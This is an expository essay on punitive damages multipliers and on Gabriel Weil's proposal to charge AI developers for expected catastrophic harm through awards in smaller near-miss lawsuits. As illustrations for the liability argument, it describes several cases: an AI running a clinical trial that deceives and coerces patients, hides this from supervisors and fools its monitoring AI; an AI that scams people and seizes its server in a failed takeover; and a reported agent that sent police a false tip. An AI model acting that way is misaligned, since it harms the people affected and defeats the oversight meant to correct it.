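# Punitive damages multipliers and charging AI developers for expected catastrophic harm

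## What damages are for and where catastrophic harm defeats them

Punitive damages are money that a court awards to an injured person on top of compensation, to punish whoever did the harm or to deter others from doing the same. Economists argue that if wrongdoers sometimes escape liability, those who are held liable should pay more than the harm they caused. The multiplier is the number by which a court multiplies the harm to reach the total award. In 2024 Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, drew on law and economics much older than AI to propose extending this idea to companies that develop advanced AI. Because a catastrophe could be so large that nobody could sue or collect afterwards, he suggests that courts charge developers for that risk earlier, in lawsuits over smaller accidents.

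### How a tort suit works

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. Car accidents, punches, medical malpractice and defective products can all lead to tort suits, in which the injured person (the plaintiff) sues another party (the defendant) for money. The usual award is compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the plaintiff's actual loss. In theory, the award should be large enough that the plaintiff would not mind whether the injury had happened. Gabriel Weil explains these basics in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 AXRP podcast interview.

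American courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, but only for bad conduct. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, the conduct must be outrageous because the defendant acted with an evil motive or with reckless indifference to other people's rights. The Constitution's due process clause also limits how far punitive damages may exceed compensation.

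The judge decides questions of law, including whether punitive damages are available. The jury decides what happened and how much the defendant owes, and a judge who dislikes the figure can overturn it only if no reasonable jury could have reached it. Some losses, such as missed wages, are fairly easy to count, but for pain and suffering the jury hears the evidence and comes up with a number. Any scheme that needs a carefully calculated award has to rely on this process.

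Under a negligence rule, a defendant owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. California's standard instruction has jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. According to Shavell's 2005 survey, *Liability for Accidents*, negligence is the dominant rule, and courts use strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a neighbor whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbor has to pay, however careful he was.

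Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is also the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. His *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that no state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product, a classification that would bring in some stricter rules. In the first suits to arrive, families have sued OpenAI over suicides they allege its chatbot encouraged, and Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases over harm to teenagers. Terrible as these cases are, they fit the ordinary pattern of a tort suit, with a plaintiff, a working court and a defendant that has money.

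### Why a firm that pays for all its harm takes the right care

Economists see tort law largely as a way to correct externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on people outside the transaction. Suppose OpenAI sells a customer a product that injures a third person. Without liability, neither the company nor the customer has a financial reason to take that injury into account, so the product's price does not reflect it. Liability gives the company such a reason by making it pay for the injury.

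It should then usually take less than the maximum amount of care, because care costs money too. Accidents are uncertain, so the calculation has to use expected values, meaning the size of each possible loss times its probability. A 10 percent chance of owing $100,000 has an expected value of $10,000, which is what a person would pay on average if he ran the same risk many times.

In an example from *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002), an accident would cause harm of 100, and the injurer can choose among three levels of care.

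| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 |

Moderate care is best for society. Going from no care to moderate care costs 3 and cuts expected harm by 5, while going from moderate to high care costs another 3 and cuts expected harm by only 2. Suppose the injurer is a firm under strict liability, which must pay 100 for every accident. The last column is then the firm's own expected cost, so the firm will choose moderate care without a court having to work out what moderate care is.

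Let *x* be the amount a firm spends on care, *h* the harm an accident would do, and *a*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes wants to minimize *x* + *a*(*x*)*h*. That sum is also the total cost to society, so the firm's best choice of *x* is also society's. At that level of care, spending another dollar would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar.

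Negligence can lead to the same result. If courts set the standard at moderate care, a firm that spends 3 on care owes nothing when an accident happens, while a firm that spends nothing faces an expected bill of 15, so a firm will spend the 3. But under negligence, courts must work out the right level of care and find out what the firm did, whereas under strict liability they only have to measure the harm.

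Negligence also lets the careful firm in the example cause expected harm of 10 without paying for any of it, so the firm will do more of the activity than it would if it bore that cost. Weil gives the example of a driver who runs somebody over. The court will ask whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil thinks negligence law would likewise protect a developer that followed every standard precaution and released a dangerous system anyway, and this is one of his main reasons for wanting strict liability for advanced AI. Ramakrishnan disagrees about the law. He argues that courts can find it negligent to release something too dangerous to release at all, and cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

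### Two ways the scheme breaks down

All of this assumes that the firm really does pay, every time and in full. Neither part of that is safe.

Injurers don't pay every time they cause harm. Some are never identified, and others escape payment because the victim can't prove the case or because suing would cost more than the harm is worth. If victims in the example above win only half the time, the firm's expected damages fall to 7.5 with no care and 5 with moderate care. Moderate care itself costs 3, bringing its total to 8, so the firm is better off taking no care. Shavell and his fellow economist A. Mitchell Polinsky proposed dividing the harm by the liability probability, the chance that a party who causes harm is held liable for it. Here a court would award 200 instead of 100, and the firm would go back to moderate care.

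Some defendants cannot pay the damages they owe in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how being "judgment-proof" in this way affects their behavior. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so he will treat the risk as if the harm were $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose at most $100 million. It may then spend too little on the plant's safety. Such defendants may not insure themselves either. If the man with $30,000 bought a full $100,000 policy, 70% of his premium would go toward covering the $70,000 that he would never have had to pay.

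The firm in the table behaves the same way if its assets are only 40. Under strict liability its expected cost is 6 with no care and 7 with moderate care, so it takes none. Under negligence it still takes moderate care, because spending 3 on care frees it from liability, and 3 is less than 6. This is a general result in Shavell's model, where negligence keeps injurers careful at lower levels of assets than strict liability does. Once the firm's assets fall below 20, it takes no care under either rule.

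Legal writers long treated the defendant who disappears and the defendant who cannot pay as one problem, and used the names interchangeably. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the two in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. A bigger award works well on a firm that has plenty of money but often escapes liability, and does nothing to a firm that already stands to lose everything. A firm with assets of 40 loses 40 whether damages are 100, 200 or 2,000. For judgment-proof injurers, Shavell considered remedies such as compulsory liability insurance, minimum assets, safety regulation and criminal penalties, and found drawbacks in each. He did not include bigger awards among them.

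### Harm that nobody could pay for

The AI catastrophes that worry researchers would cause more harm than even a defendant much richer than Shavell's utility could pay for. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) gives the examples of cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, and loss of human control. Harm is non-compensable when no court could award or collect compensation for it, and Weil distinguishes several degrees of non-compensability.

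The mildest way catastrophic harm can defeat damages is by bankrupting the developer. In the AXRP interview, Weil puts the largest available liability policies at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when assessing safety rules, so at that figure such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion, a thousand times as much. Weil notes that tort awards per death tend to be somewhat lower, but the difference is far too small to close that gap. The developer would go bankrupt long before the millionth death, and after that it would have no financial reason to prevent more.

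A disaster that stops the legal system from functioning is worse still, and human extinction is worse again, because it leaves no one to sue. The nuclear utility's owners at least lose their $100 million, but a developer whose system brought down the courts would pay no damages. Weil grants that the prospect of suffering or dying with everyone else would deter the people who run the company somewhat, but he doesn't think fear for their own lives weighs as heavily as eight billion lives and the whole human future should. Extinction is also the most extreme case of the first failure, since the probability of liability is then zero, and a court can't calculate an award by dividing the harm by zero.

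Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that such events make up most of the danger, and expected values show how that could be so. In his illustration, a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second, with about eight billion people alive, to 8,000. Extinction is a hundred times less likely but accounts for almost 99 percent of the total. These figures are hypothetical, and a reader who thinks both events are far less likely may conclude that ordinary damages for ordinary accidents cover most of the danger.

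Even when nobody could pay for a loss, somebody may be able to pay for the risk of it. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but very probably won't, so the expected loss is only about $100,000. An owner who could never cover the accident might easily cover the $100,000. Similarly, a developer that paid for the risk of catastrophe when it took the risk would be paying while it was solvent and the courts were open. However, a tort suit needs an injured plaintiff, and there isn't one until the catastrophe happens.

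Smaller accidents do have plaintiffs, so the question is whether larger awards in those cases can make up for the failure of damages in a catastrophe.

The economic starting point is Polinsky and Shavell's formula, though it addresses defendants who escape liability, not harms too large to pay for. Weil proposes that courts increase the award after a near miss to account for the risk of catastrophe. A near miss is an accident small enough to compensate that shows a catastrophe could have happened. He combines this with strict liability and, according to a Harvard (2026) talk summary, insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Others would make developers pay in advance, through compulsory insurance or a tax, so that payment doesn't depend on a smaller accident happening first.

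Ramakrishnan prefers negligence together with regulation before any harm occurs, partly because he expects the fear of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating their own risks. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) had earlier argued that tort law has an important but subsidiary role, which Weil paraphrases as mostly filling gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people and do not pay for them.

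## The case for dividing harm by the probability of being held liable

Weil's proposal builds on a formula that economists developed for the more ordinary case of wrongdoers who sometimes escape liability. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued that if the aim is deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability, and should use them to make up for that chance. This conflicts with much of what American courts do, and other economists have pointed out that the formula works only under conditions that many lawsuits don't meet.

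### Deriving the formula

Let *H* be the harm an accident causes, *p* the liability probability, and *D* the total damages a court awards if it holds the firm liable. The firm pays *D* with probability *p* and otherwise pays nothing, so each accident costs it *pD* on average. If courts award only compensation, *D* equals *H* and the firm expects to pay just *pH*. For the expected payment to equal the harm, we need

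*pD* = *H*, and therefore *D* = *H*/*p*.

Compensation makes up *H* of this total. The rest is the punitive part:

*D* − *H* = *H*/*p* − *H* = *H*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

Suppose an accident causes $100,000 of harm and the firm has a 25 percent chance of being held liable. Total damages should be $400,000, of which $100,000 is compensatory and $300,000 is punitive. The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, (1 − *p*)/*p*, equals the odds of escaping liability. When *p* is 25 percent, the firm escapes liability for three accidents, on average, for every one it pays for, so the $400,000 covers the harm from all four.

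The formula also restores the incentive to take care. A firm that spends *x* on care, and so has a chance *a*(*x*) of causing an accident, expects a total cost of *x* + *a*(*x*)*pD*. Substituting *H*/*p* for *D* cancels the *p* and leaves *x* + *a*(*x*)*H*, the sum a firm paying for every accident would minimize.

The award climbs steeply as escape becomes more likely. For a harm of $100,000:

| Liability probability | Total damages | Punitive part |
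|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 25% | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |
| 1% | $10,000,000 | $9,900,000 |

Toward the bottom of the table, small errors in the probability change the award a lot. A court that puts the liability probability at 2 percent when it is really 1 percent will award half of what it should. The awards also start to exceed what some defendants own. A firm with $5 million in assets can't pay a $10 million award, so with a 1 percent chance of liability it expects to lose at most $50,000 per accident, half the harm it does. The formula assumes the defendant can pay *H*/*p*, which is a much stronger assumption than that it can pay *H*.

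It also assumes that firms care only about averages. Polinsky and Shavell's survey of the theory of fines, *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998), notes that people who dislike risk are easier to deter, so the best fine for them will usually be below *H*/*p*. Rhee argues in *A financial economic theory of punitive damages* that the standard theory overlooks the real problem with punitive damages, their variance. Dividing by a small probability produces rare and enormous awards, which are hard to predict and can push companies into financial distress, a cost to society.

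The idea is much older than the law-and-economics movement. Cesare Beccaria had an early version in the 1760s, and Jeremy Bentham wrote more explicitly that because offenders always have some chance of escape, "it is necessary to increase the value of the punishment". Economists mostly left the subject alone until 1968, when Gary Becker published an influential article that treated the chance of catching an offender as something the government chooses. A $4,000 fine that catches a quarter of offenders and a $10,000 fine that catches a tenth both have an expected value of $1,000, but the second takes fewer police to enforce. Richard Posner gave escape from liability as a reason for punitive damages in his 1972 textbook, and as a judge he later relied on similar reasoning in *Mathias v. Accor*, a case about bedbugs in a motel.

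In Becker's model, a public authority decides how hard to look for offenders. Tort law has no such authority, so the probability of being held liable depends on what victims, lawyers, judges and defendants each do. Much of the later criticism of the formula starts from this difference.

### When the firm has no chance of escape

If *p* is 1, the punitive part of the formula is zero, however badly the firm behaved. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon had practically no chance of avoiding a lawsuit or denying that the spilled oil was its own. On Polinsky and Shavell's principle, full compensation would have been enough to give oil companies the right incentives, and the $5 billion in punitive damages that a jury awarded in 1994 would have been far too much.

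However, this argument only works if compensation covers the harm. In *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, the law professor Steve Calandrillo agrees with Polinsky and Shavell about what punitive damages are for, yet he contributed to a Supreme Court brief supporting the plaintiffs' claim for punitive damages against Exxon. He identifies three kinds of uncompensated loss. Maritime law largely excluded the economic losses of fishermen and of tourism in the area, plaintiffs recovered nothing for harm still unknown at the time of trial, and the law barred damages for emotional and cultural harm.

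The formula can also account for harm that the law does not compensate. Suppose an accident does $100 million of harm but the law allows compensation for only $60 million of it. Even a firm that is certain to be held liable would pay $40 million too little, so the court would have to award another $40 million for the firm to pay for all the harm. This adjustment is the closest the standard theory comes to addressing catastrophic risk, where the harm is a kind that courts can never compensate.

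When compensation already covers all the harm, adding punitive damages makes matters worse. In Shavell's example of three levels of care, the firm's accidents cause harm of 100 and moderate care is best. If liability is certain but courts award 300, the firm expects to spend 45 with no care, 33 with moderate care and 30 with high care. It will therefore choose high care, although moving from moderate to high care costs 3 and prevents only 2 of expected harm.

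The firm wastes little on precautions here, but the product's price rises substantially. If each unit sold carries this risk to bystanders, care and liability now add 30 to the cost of a unit, compared with 13 when courts award 100. Someone who would have paid up to 20 above the ordinary production cost stops buying, even though care and accidents really cost only 14. If nobody will pay the extra 30, the firm withdraws a product that was worth having. Calandrillo warns that awards based on how offensive the defendant's behavior was also lead to prices that are too high and too few purchases.

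The size of the award matters less under negligence than under strict liability, because a negligence rule lets a firm avoid liability by taking reasonable care. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell's survey of fines, a $700 precaution would prevent $1,000 of harm, and the chance of detection is 25 percent. The formula gives a fine of $4,000, but any fine above $2,800 would be enough to make the firm take the precaution, because a quarter of it is more than $700. A much larger fine wouldn't cause excessive care either, as long as courts never make mistakes about who was at fault. Under strict liability, the rule Weil favors for advanced AI, a firm is liable even if it took reasonable care, so every additional dollar in the award changes its calculations.

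### Why blame and wealth drop out

American juries may consider how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was and, in many cases, how wealthy the defendant is, but the formula includes neither. The Supreme Court has called reprehensibility the most important sign of whether a punitive award is reasonable, and the judge in the Exxon case told jurors to consider the company's wealth.

A company's wealth doesn't change whether a precaution is worth taking. If a precaution costs $3 and saves $5 in expected damages, a large company gains $2 by taking it, and so does a small one. Polinsky and Shavell (2006) presented their views to the Supreme Court in *Brief Amicus Curiae*, which supported the tobacco company Philip Morris. By the summary of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that joined the brief, the argument is that companies decide on the basis of profits, so damages equal to the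 harm generally give large and small ones alike every incentive to take the necessary precautions. A company that ignored costs because they were small relative to its total revenue would waste money. This undercuts the argument, often made by trial lawyers, that it takes a bigger award to get a bigger company's attention.

Damages still fail to deter defendants who are judgment-proof, but that gives no reason to charge rich ones more.

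Reprehensibility is more complicated, because blameworthy behavior often affects the probability of being held liable. A company that destroys its test results or lies to regulators lowers that probability, so the formula gives a larger award. But the formula doesn't increase the award against a company that does something outrageous in full public view.

Polinsky and Shavell allow one exception. Suppose a man would get $10,000 worth of enjoyment from punching a stranger, and the punch would do $6,000 of harm. If damages equal the harm, he will throw the punch and pay. Economists would usually accept that result because the gain exceeds the harm, but society doesn't want to protect this kind of gain. Punitive damages may then be needed to remove it, even if the man is certain to be caught. This exception covers malicious acts, and it doesn't obviously apply to a company that takes a risk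 to make a useful product.

In a separate analysis, Polinsky and Shavell found that it is generally better to base damages on the victim's harm than on the injurer's gain, because courts make mistakes. Suppose an act would gain the injurer $100 and cause $1,000 of harm. If damages equal the gain and a court underestimates the gain by 10 percent, the injurer pays $90 and still profits by $10, so he commits the act and society loses $900. If damages equal the harm and the court underestimates the harm by 10 percent, the injurer would owe $900 for a $100 gain, so he doesn't commit the act. When the harm is much larger than the gain, damages based on harm can therefore deter the act even if the court makes a fairly large error, provided that the defendant can pay and that the award also makes up for any chance of escaping liability.

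### When behaving better also lowers the chance of liability

The year after Polinsky and Shavell's article, Craswell (1999) argued in *Deterrence and Damages* that the multiplier is "almost never necessary" for the right amount of deterrence. He accepts the arithmetic but objects to the assumption behind it that a firm's probability of being held liable stays the same whatever the firm does.

He starts with a firm that has a 1 percent chance of a toxic leak causing $6 million in damage. The firm could alter its operations to reduce the damage to $5 million, with the same chance of a leak. This would reduce expected harm from $60,000 to $50,000, so the alteration is worth making if it costs less than $10,000. But if the firm has only a 25 percent chance of being held liable for a leak, the alteration reduces the ordinary damages it can expect to pay from $15,000 to $12,500. It saves only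 $2,500, so it has no financial reason to make an alteration that costs more than that. Multiplying damages by four brings the saving back to $10,000.

But a firm that behaves better is usually less likely to be held liable. Suppose the alteration also reduces the liability probability from 25 to 20 percent, because the firm's conduct now looks less bad to a jury. The expected bills become:

| Award | Without the alteration | With the alteration | Saving |
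|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | $15,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Double damages in every case | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Four times damages in every case | $60,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Four or five times, depending on the case | $60,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

The firm now has two reasons to improve, a smaller bill if it loses and a smaller chance of losing. If courts apply a multiplier of four to everyone, they also multiply the saving from the smaller chance of losing, and the firm would spend up to $20,000 on an alteration worth $10,000. Double damages for everyone would make the firm's saving equal to the alteration's $10,000 value. The original formula would too, but only if the court recalculates the multiplier for each case, using five for the firm that made the alteration and four for the firm that didn't. The better-behaved firm then pays the larger multiple, which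 may be hard to explain to a jury.

The effect can be stronger than this. If the alteration reduced the probability of liability to 10 percent, the firm's expected liability under ordinary damages would fall from $15,000 to $5,000, giving it the full $10,000 incentive without a multiplier. Below 10 percent, damages would have to be less than the harm to avoid making the incentive too large. Craswell concludes more generally that if the law uses one multiplier for all defendants, it should usually be lower than 1/*p*. A single multiplier of 1/*p* does as well as one set case by case only when the defendant's behavior doesn't affect the probability of liability.

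Legal systems already use cruder tools than a case-by-case multiplier. American antitrust law triples damages for every defendant, and a driver who runs a stop sign may pay the same $100 however likely he was to be caught. Craswell points out that a fixed fine can work too, though the right level could be above or below *H*/*p*. Courts could also change the standard of conduct instead of the penalty. These alternatives spare juries from estimating a probability in each case. But whoever sets the uniform multiplier or fine has to know how quickly the probability of liability changes as conduct gets worse, which may be no easier to find out.

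The alternatives also differ in how they affect the amount of an activity firms do, which the last column of the table doesn't show. Under double damages, a firm that makes the alteration expects to pay $20,000 for an activity that causes $50,000 of expected harm. It makes the right choice about the alteration, but it will do too much of the activity because it pays for less than the full harm. Under case-by-case multipliers, it expects to pay the full $50,000. Craswell lists activity levels among the considerations in choosing a remedy, and concludes that the traditional multiplier may be the best choice in a fairly small set of cases. Weil's objection to negligence, that it ignores whether an activity was worth its danger, is a reason to put AI in that set.

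### Lawsuits cost money, and larger awards attract more of them

A larger award also affects who sues. Many defendants escape liability because their victims decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble, and multiplied damages may well persuade those victims to sue. Hylton and Miceli (2002) illustrate this in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* If one victim in ten sues, the formula calls for a multiplier of ten. If the larger award then leads every victim to sue, the injurer pays ten times the harm it caused.

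The court therefore needs the probability of liability at the increased award. Suppose an accident causes $100,000 of harm, and a quarter of victims would sue for that amount but half would sue for $400,000. The formula sets the award at $400,000, so the firm pays $200,000 per accident on average, twice the harm. If 40 percent would sue for $250,000, that is the right award, because the firm then pays $100,000 per accident on average. In symbols, the probability is a function *p*(*D*) of the award *D*, and the court has to find the award at which *p*(*D*) × *D* equals the harm *H*. How much this matters depends on why defendants escape liability. A larger award will bring many more victims to court when they know who hurt them and only the expense of suing holds them back, but it will do less when nobody can trace the harm.

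Lawsuits also use up resources, and Hylton and Miceli's main concern is that the formula ignores this. In their example, an accident causes a loss of $100. Care costs $20 and reduces the chance of an accident from 75 to 25 percent. Going to court costs each side $61. If victims sue, the injurer takes care, and the total expected cost to society is $20 plus a quarter of $222, or $75.50. If victims can't sue, the injurer takes no care, and the expected cost is $75. Society would therefore be slightly better off without lawsuits, even though spending $20 on care reduces expected accident losses by $50.

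They therefore distinguish two multipliers. One makes the injurer bear the full cost of each accident, including what the victim spends on the lawsuit. It is always above one, and it grows as litigation becomes more expensive relative to the harm. The other minimizes total costs, and it can fall below one, or even to zero, because some lawsuits cost more than the accidents they prevent. Using data from two RAND Corporation studies, they estimated that the multiplier for full deterrence was roughly two for American torts overall and for car accidents. They found no strong case for multiplying damages in medical malpractice. They call these estimates preliminary, and the figures come from ordinary accidents, in which legal fees can be a large share of a claim. In a suit over a very large harm, fixed legal costs would be a tiny share.

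Some legal costs grow with the stakes, however, since both sides hire more lawyers and experts when more money is in dispute. In *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) modeled accidents in which a victim who sues always wins, and let both sides' costs rise with the award. They showed that the best award can be anywhere from zero to the harm plus the victim's legal costs, and they think it will often be less than the harm. In one of their examples, each side spends $2,500 plus 30 cents for every dollar of damages, and the best award is $5,459 for a $10,000 harm and $10,702 for a $25,000 harm.

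The 30 cents has an empirical basis. Polinsky and Shavell report that for every dollar a tort victim receives, the two sides together spend about a dollar on litigation. They infer that lowering damages by a dollar would save about 67 cents in legal costs. Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on how much the award helps prevent accidents. They note that it may help little when a firm already faces strict safety regulation or strong pressure from its customers.

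The model leaves out the possibility that a firm escapes liability, which was the reason for multiplying damages, so it doesn't refute the 1998 formula. But it does show that *H*/*p*, the award that makes a firm face the harm it causes, may be considerably larger than the award that is best for society once the cost of lawsuits is counted.

### Evidence on whether punitive damages deter

All of these models assume that firms respond to expected damages. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, looked for this response by comparing states that allow punitive damages with states that don't. He examined accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and insurance performance, among other measures, and found no significant deterrent effect. He concluded that the awards do substantial economic harm because they fall on companies more or less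 at random. Multinational Monitor (1999), a magazine critical of large corporations, pointed out that Exxon paid for part of the research, which the article discloses in a footnote.

The funding is a reason for caution, but the design of the comparison also limits what it can show. A company that sells the same product all over the country has little reason to make it more dangerous for the few states without punitive damages. And no state awards punitive damages according to the formula, so a finding that existing awards don't deter is weak evidence about awards that track the chance of escaping liability. Polinsky and Shavell would expect awards based on outrage and wealth to be a poor guide for companies. Viscusi's result does undermine the assumption that large awards must already be making companies safer.

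### Punitive damages as condemnation

Many people would object that juries award punitive damages to declare that the defendant did something disgraceful. Calandrillo, who thinks the law should abandon this view, traces it from Roman law, where the payment could stand for an insult more than for a loss, to the Supreme Court's description of punitive damages as private fines for reprehensible conduct. On this view, the formula's results can seem backward. A company that knowingly and openly sells a dangerous product, and is sure to lose in court, owes no punitive damages, while a conscientious company whose pollution is hard to trace could owe several times the harm it caused.

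Polinsky and Shavell treat punishment as a legitimate aim, separate from deterrence, and ask whether punitive damages achieve it. They think the awards do so straightforwardly when the defendant is an individual. When the defendant is a corporation, the money often comes from shareholders and customers, while the employees who did wrong may be no worse off, so there is good reason to doubt that a large award punishes the right people. This matters much less for deterrence, because shareholders who stand to lose money have a reason to want managers who avoid accidents, and customers will buy less of a dangerous product when its price rises.

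Calandrillo replies that nobody can put a consistent price on moral disapproval. Two juries may agree that a company behaved terribly and still have no way to decide between $1 million and $100 million. The formula at least identifies facts that would settle the amount. But nobody observes the probability of liability directly, and when Viscusi, in *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, gave deterrence formulas to 353 people eligible for jury service, few arrived at the right figure. The economists have a better account of what the jury should try to calculate, but that doesn't show that actual awards would be less arbitrary.

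Neither reply shows that condemnation has no value. Craswell includes the law's symbolic effects among the factors to weigh when choosing a remedy, and a multiplier awkwardly applies the language of punishment to defendants who may have done nothing shameful. Calandrillo would solve this by dropping the requirement of egregious conduct, so that courts could award punitive damages whenever a defendant might have escaped liability. The Supreme Court has moved in the other direction. According to Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, it has "all but rejected" economic deterrence as a rationale and increasingly emphasized retribution. She adds that punitive damages are a matter of state law, so state courts and legislatures have some freedom to adopt deterrence as their goal.

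## The case for charging catastrophic risk to smaller incidents

Multiplying damages can't help with a catastrophe that closes the courts or bankrupts the developer, so Weil proposes collecting damages earlier, after a near miss.

In a draft dated January 2024, Weil proposed punitive damages that "pull forward" liability for catastrophes into cases where compensation is feasible. The paper is due to appear in the Oregon Law Review in 2027 under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Weil kept the main parts of the proposal in a talk at Harvard in February 2026.

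### A clinical trial that goes wrong

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When the system can't recruit enough patients honestly, it lies to some and coerces others instead of reporting the problem. It hides this from its supervisors and fools a less capable but more trusted AI system that is supposed to monitor it. Patients become seriously ill, find out what happened and sue.

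Suppose there are 100 of them and each has suffered $100,000 of harm. Compensatory damages come to $10 million, and ordinary law would probably require nothing more. But the developer now knows it released a system that would deceive people to reach a goal and was fairly good at it. Weil argues that the developer was lucky. Perhaps the system's goals didn't extend beyond this one trial, or it planned only a short way ahead, or it understood little about its own situation. A system with broader goals might have behaved well until it could do far more damage, and the developer could not have been confident beforehand that this one would fail with so little harm.

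Now suppose the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe too large to compensate, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected catastrophic harm, *N*, is 0.2 percent of $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Weil would divide this among the patients, so each would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensatory damages. That ratio of 200 to 1 is far above what American courts normally allow.

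He has also described a failed takeover in which an AI system scams people online to build up resources, and perhaps seizes control of the server it runs on, before somebody shuts it down. The people it scammed could sue, and the same reasoning would apply to their lawsuits.

### The formula, term by term

A real system might injure many people in different ways, so Weil needs a rule for dividing *N* among them. In Weil's 2024 post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff are

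*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*).

*N* is the probability of each non-compensable outcome times the harm it would cause, summed over all such outcomes. It can be very large even when the probabilities are tiny. In one version of the post's clinical trial example, the system had a one in a million chance of causing human extinction, so *N* is a millionth of the value of everything extinction would destroy. At the regulators' figure of $10 million a life, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, which makes *N* $80 billion, not counting anyone not yet born. Tort law would give a lower number, because damages for a death generally leave out the value of the life to the person who died. Weil calls this a quirk of the law and wants to change it.

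*CP* is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, $100,000 for each patient. The formula multiplies by *CP*, so an incident that injures nobody produces no award, however frightening it was. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal AI agents had tried to fill out State Department visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the applications were incomplete and never went through, and that the tip was flagged as spam, so probably nobody had damages to claim.

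*CT* is the total compensable harm, so *CP*/*CT* is the plaintiff's share of it. In the clinical trial, each patient's share is one hundredth. A patient with injuries three times as bad would collect three times as much.

The last part of the formula uses elasticity, which is the percentage fall in catastrophic risk divided by the percentage fall in a smaller harm from the same precautions. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2. *EP* is the elasticity for this plaintiff's injury, and *EA* is the average for all compensable harms. Dividing *EP* by *EA* gives more of the money to plaintiffs whose injuries are closely connected to the catastrophe.

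Different kinds of failure should have different elasticities. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes systems that aren't capable enough for the job from capable systems that pursue the wrong goals. The lies told to patients are a failure of the second kind. If the same system had also miscalculated some drug doses because it was bad at arithmetic, fixing the arithmetic would presumably do little to prevent a catastrophe.

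Suppose the system injures 100 patients by deceiving them and another 100 by miscalculating doses, and each patient suffers $100,000 in compensable harm. The total is $20 million. If the elasticity is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the dosing errors, the average is 0.6.

| Injury | Share of harm, per patient | Relative elasticity | Punitive damages per patient | Total for 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
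| Deception | 1/200 | 1/0.6 | $16.7 million | $1.67 billion |
| Dosing error | 1/200 | 0.2/0.6 | $3.3 million | $0.33 billion |

The low elasticity cuts a misdosed patient's award to a fifth of a deceived patient's. But the two groups together still receive $2 billion, because the formula only changes how the money is divided between them. If the dosing errors were the only harm, the average elasticity would also be 0.2, the ratio would be 1, and each misdosed patient would get $20 million. A jury might well be reluctant to award that much. It could instead multiply *N* by the elasticity itself, which would give each patient $4 million, but then the developer would pay for only a fifth of the catastrophic risk.

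Elasticity also depends on which precautions the developer would choose. On AXRP, Weil described it as the extent to which costly measures against the specific harm would also tend to reduce the catastrophic risk. A developer could stop the lies to patients by training the model to be more honest, or by having an employee phone every recruit before the trial. Better training might make the system safer everywhere, while the phone calls protect only the people in this trial. If the calls are much cheaper, the elasticity is low, even though deception is the kind of AI failure people worry about.

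### Collecting the whole risk from the cases that reach court

How large the total award should be follows from Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning. Let *c* be the chance of a catastrophe and *K* the harm it would do, so that *N* = *cK*. The developer pays nothing after the catastrophe. Let *q* be the near-miss liability probability, the chance that the developer's conduct leads to a near miss for which it is held liable, and let *P* be the total punitive damages it then pays. Its expected punitive payment is

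(*c* × 0) + (*q* × *P*) = *qP*.

For this to equal the expected catastrophic harm, we need *qP* = *N*, and therefore *P* = *N*/*q*.

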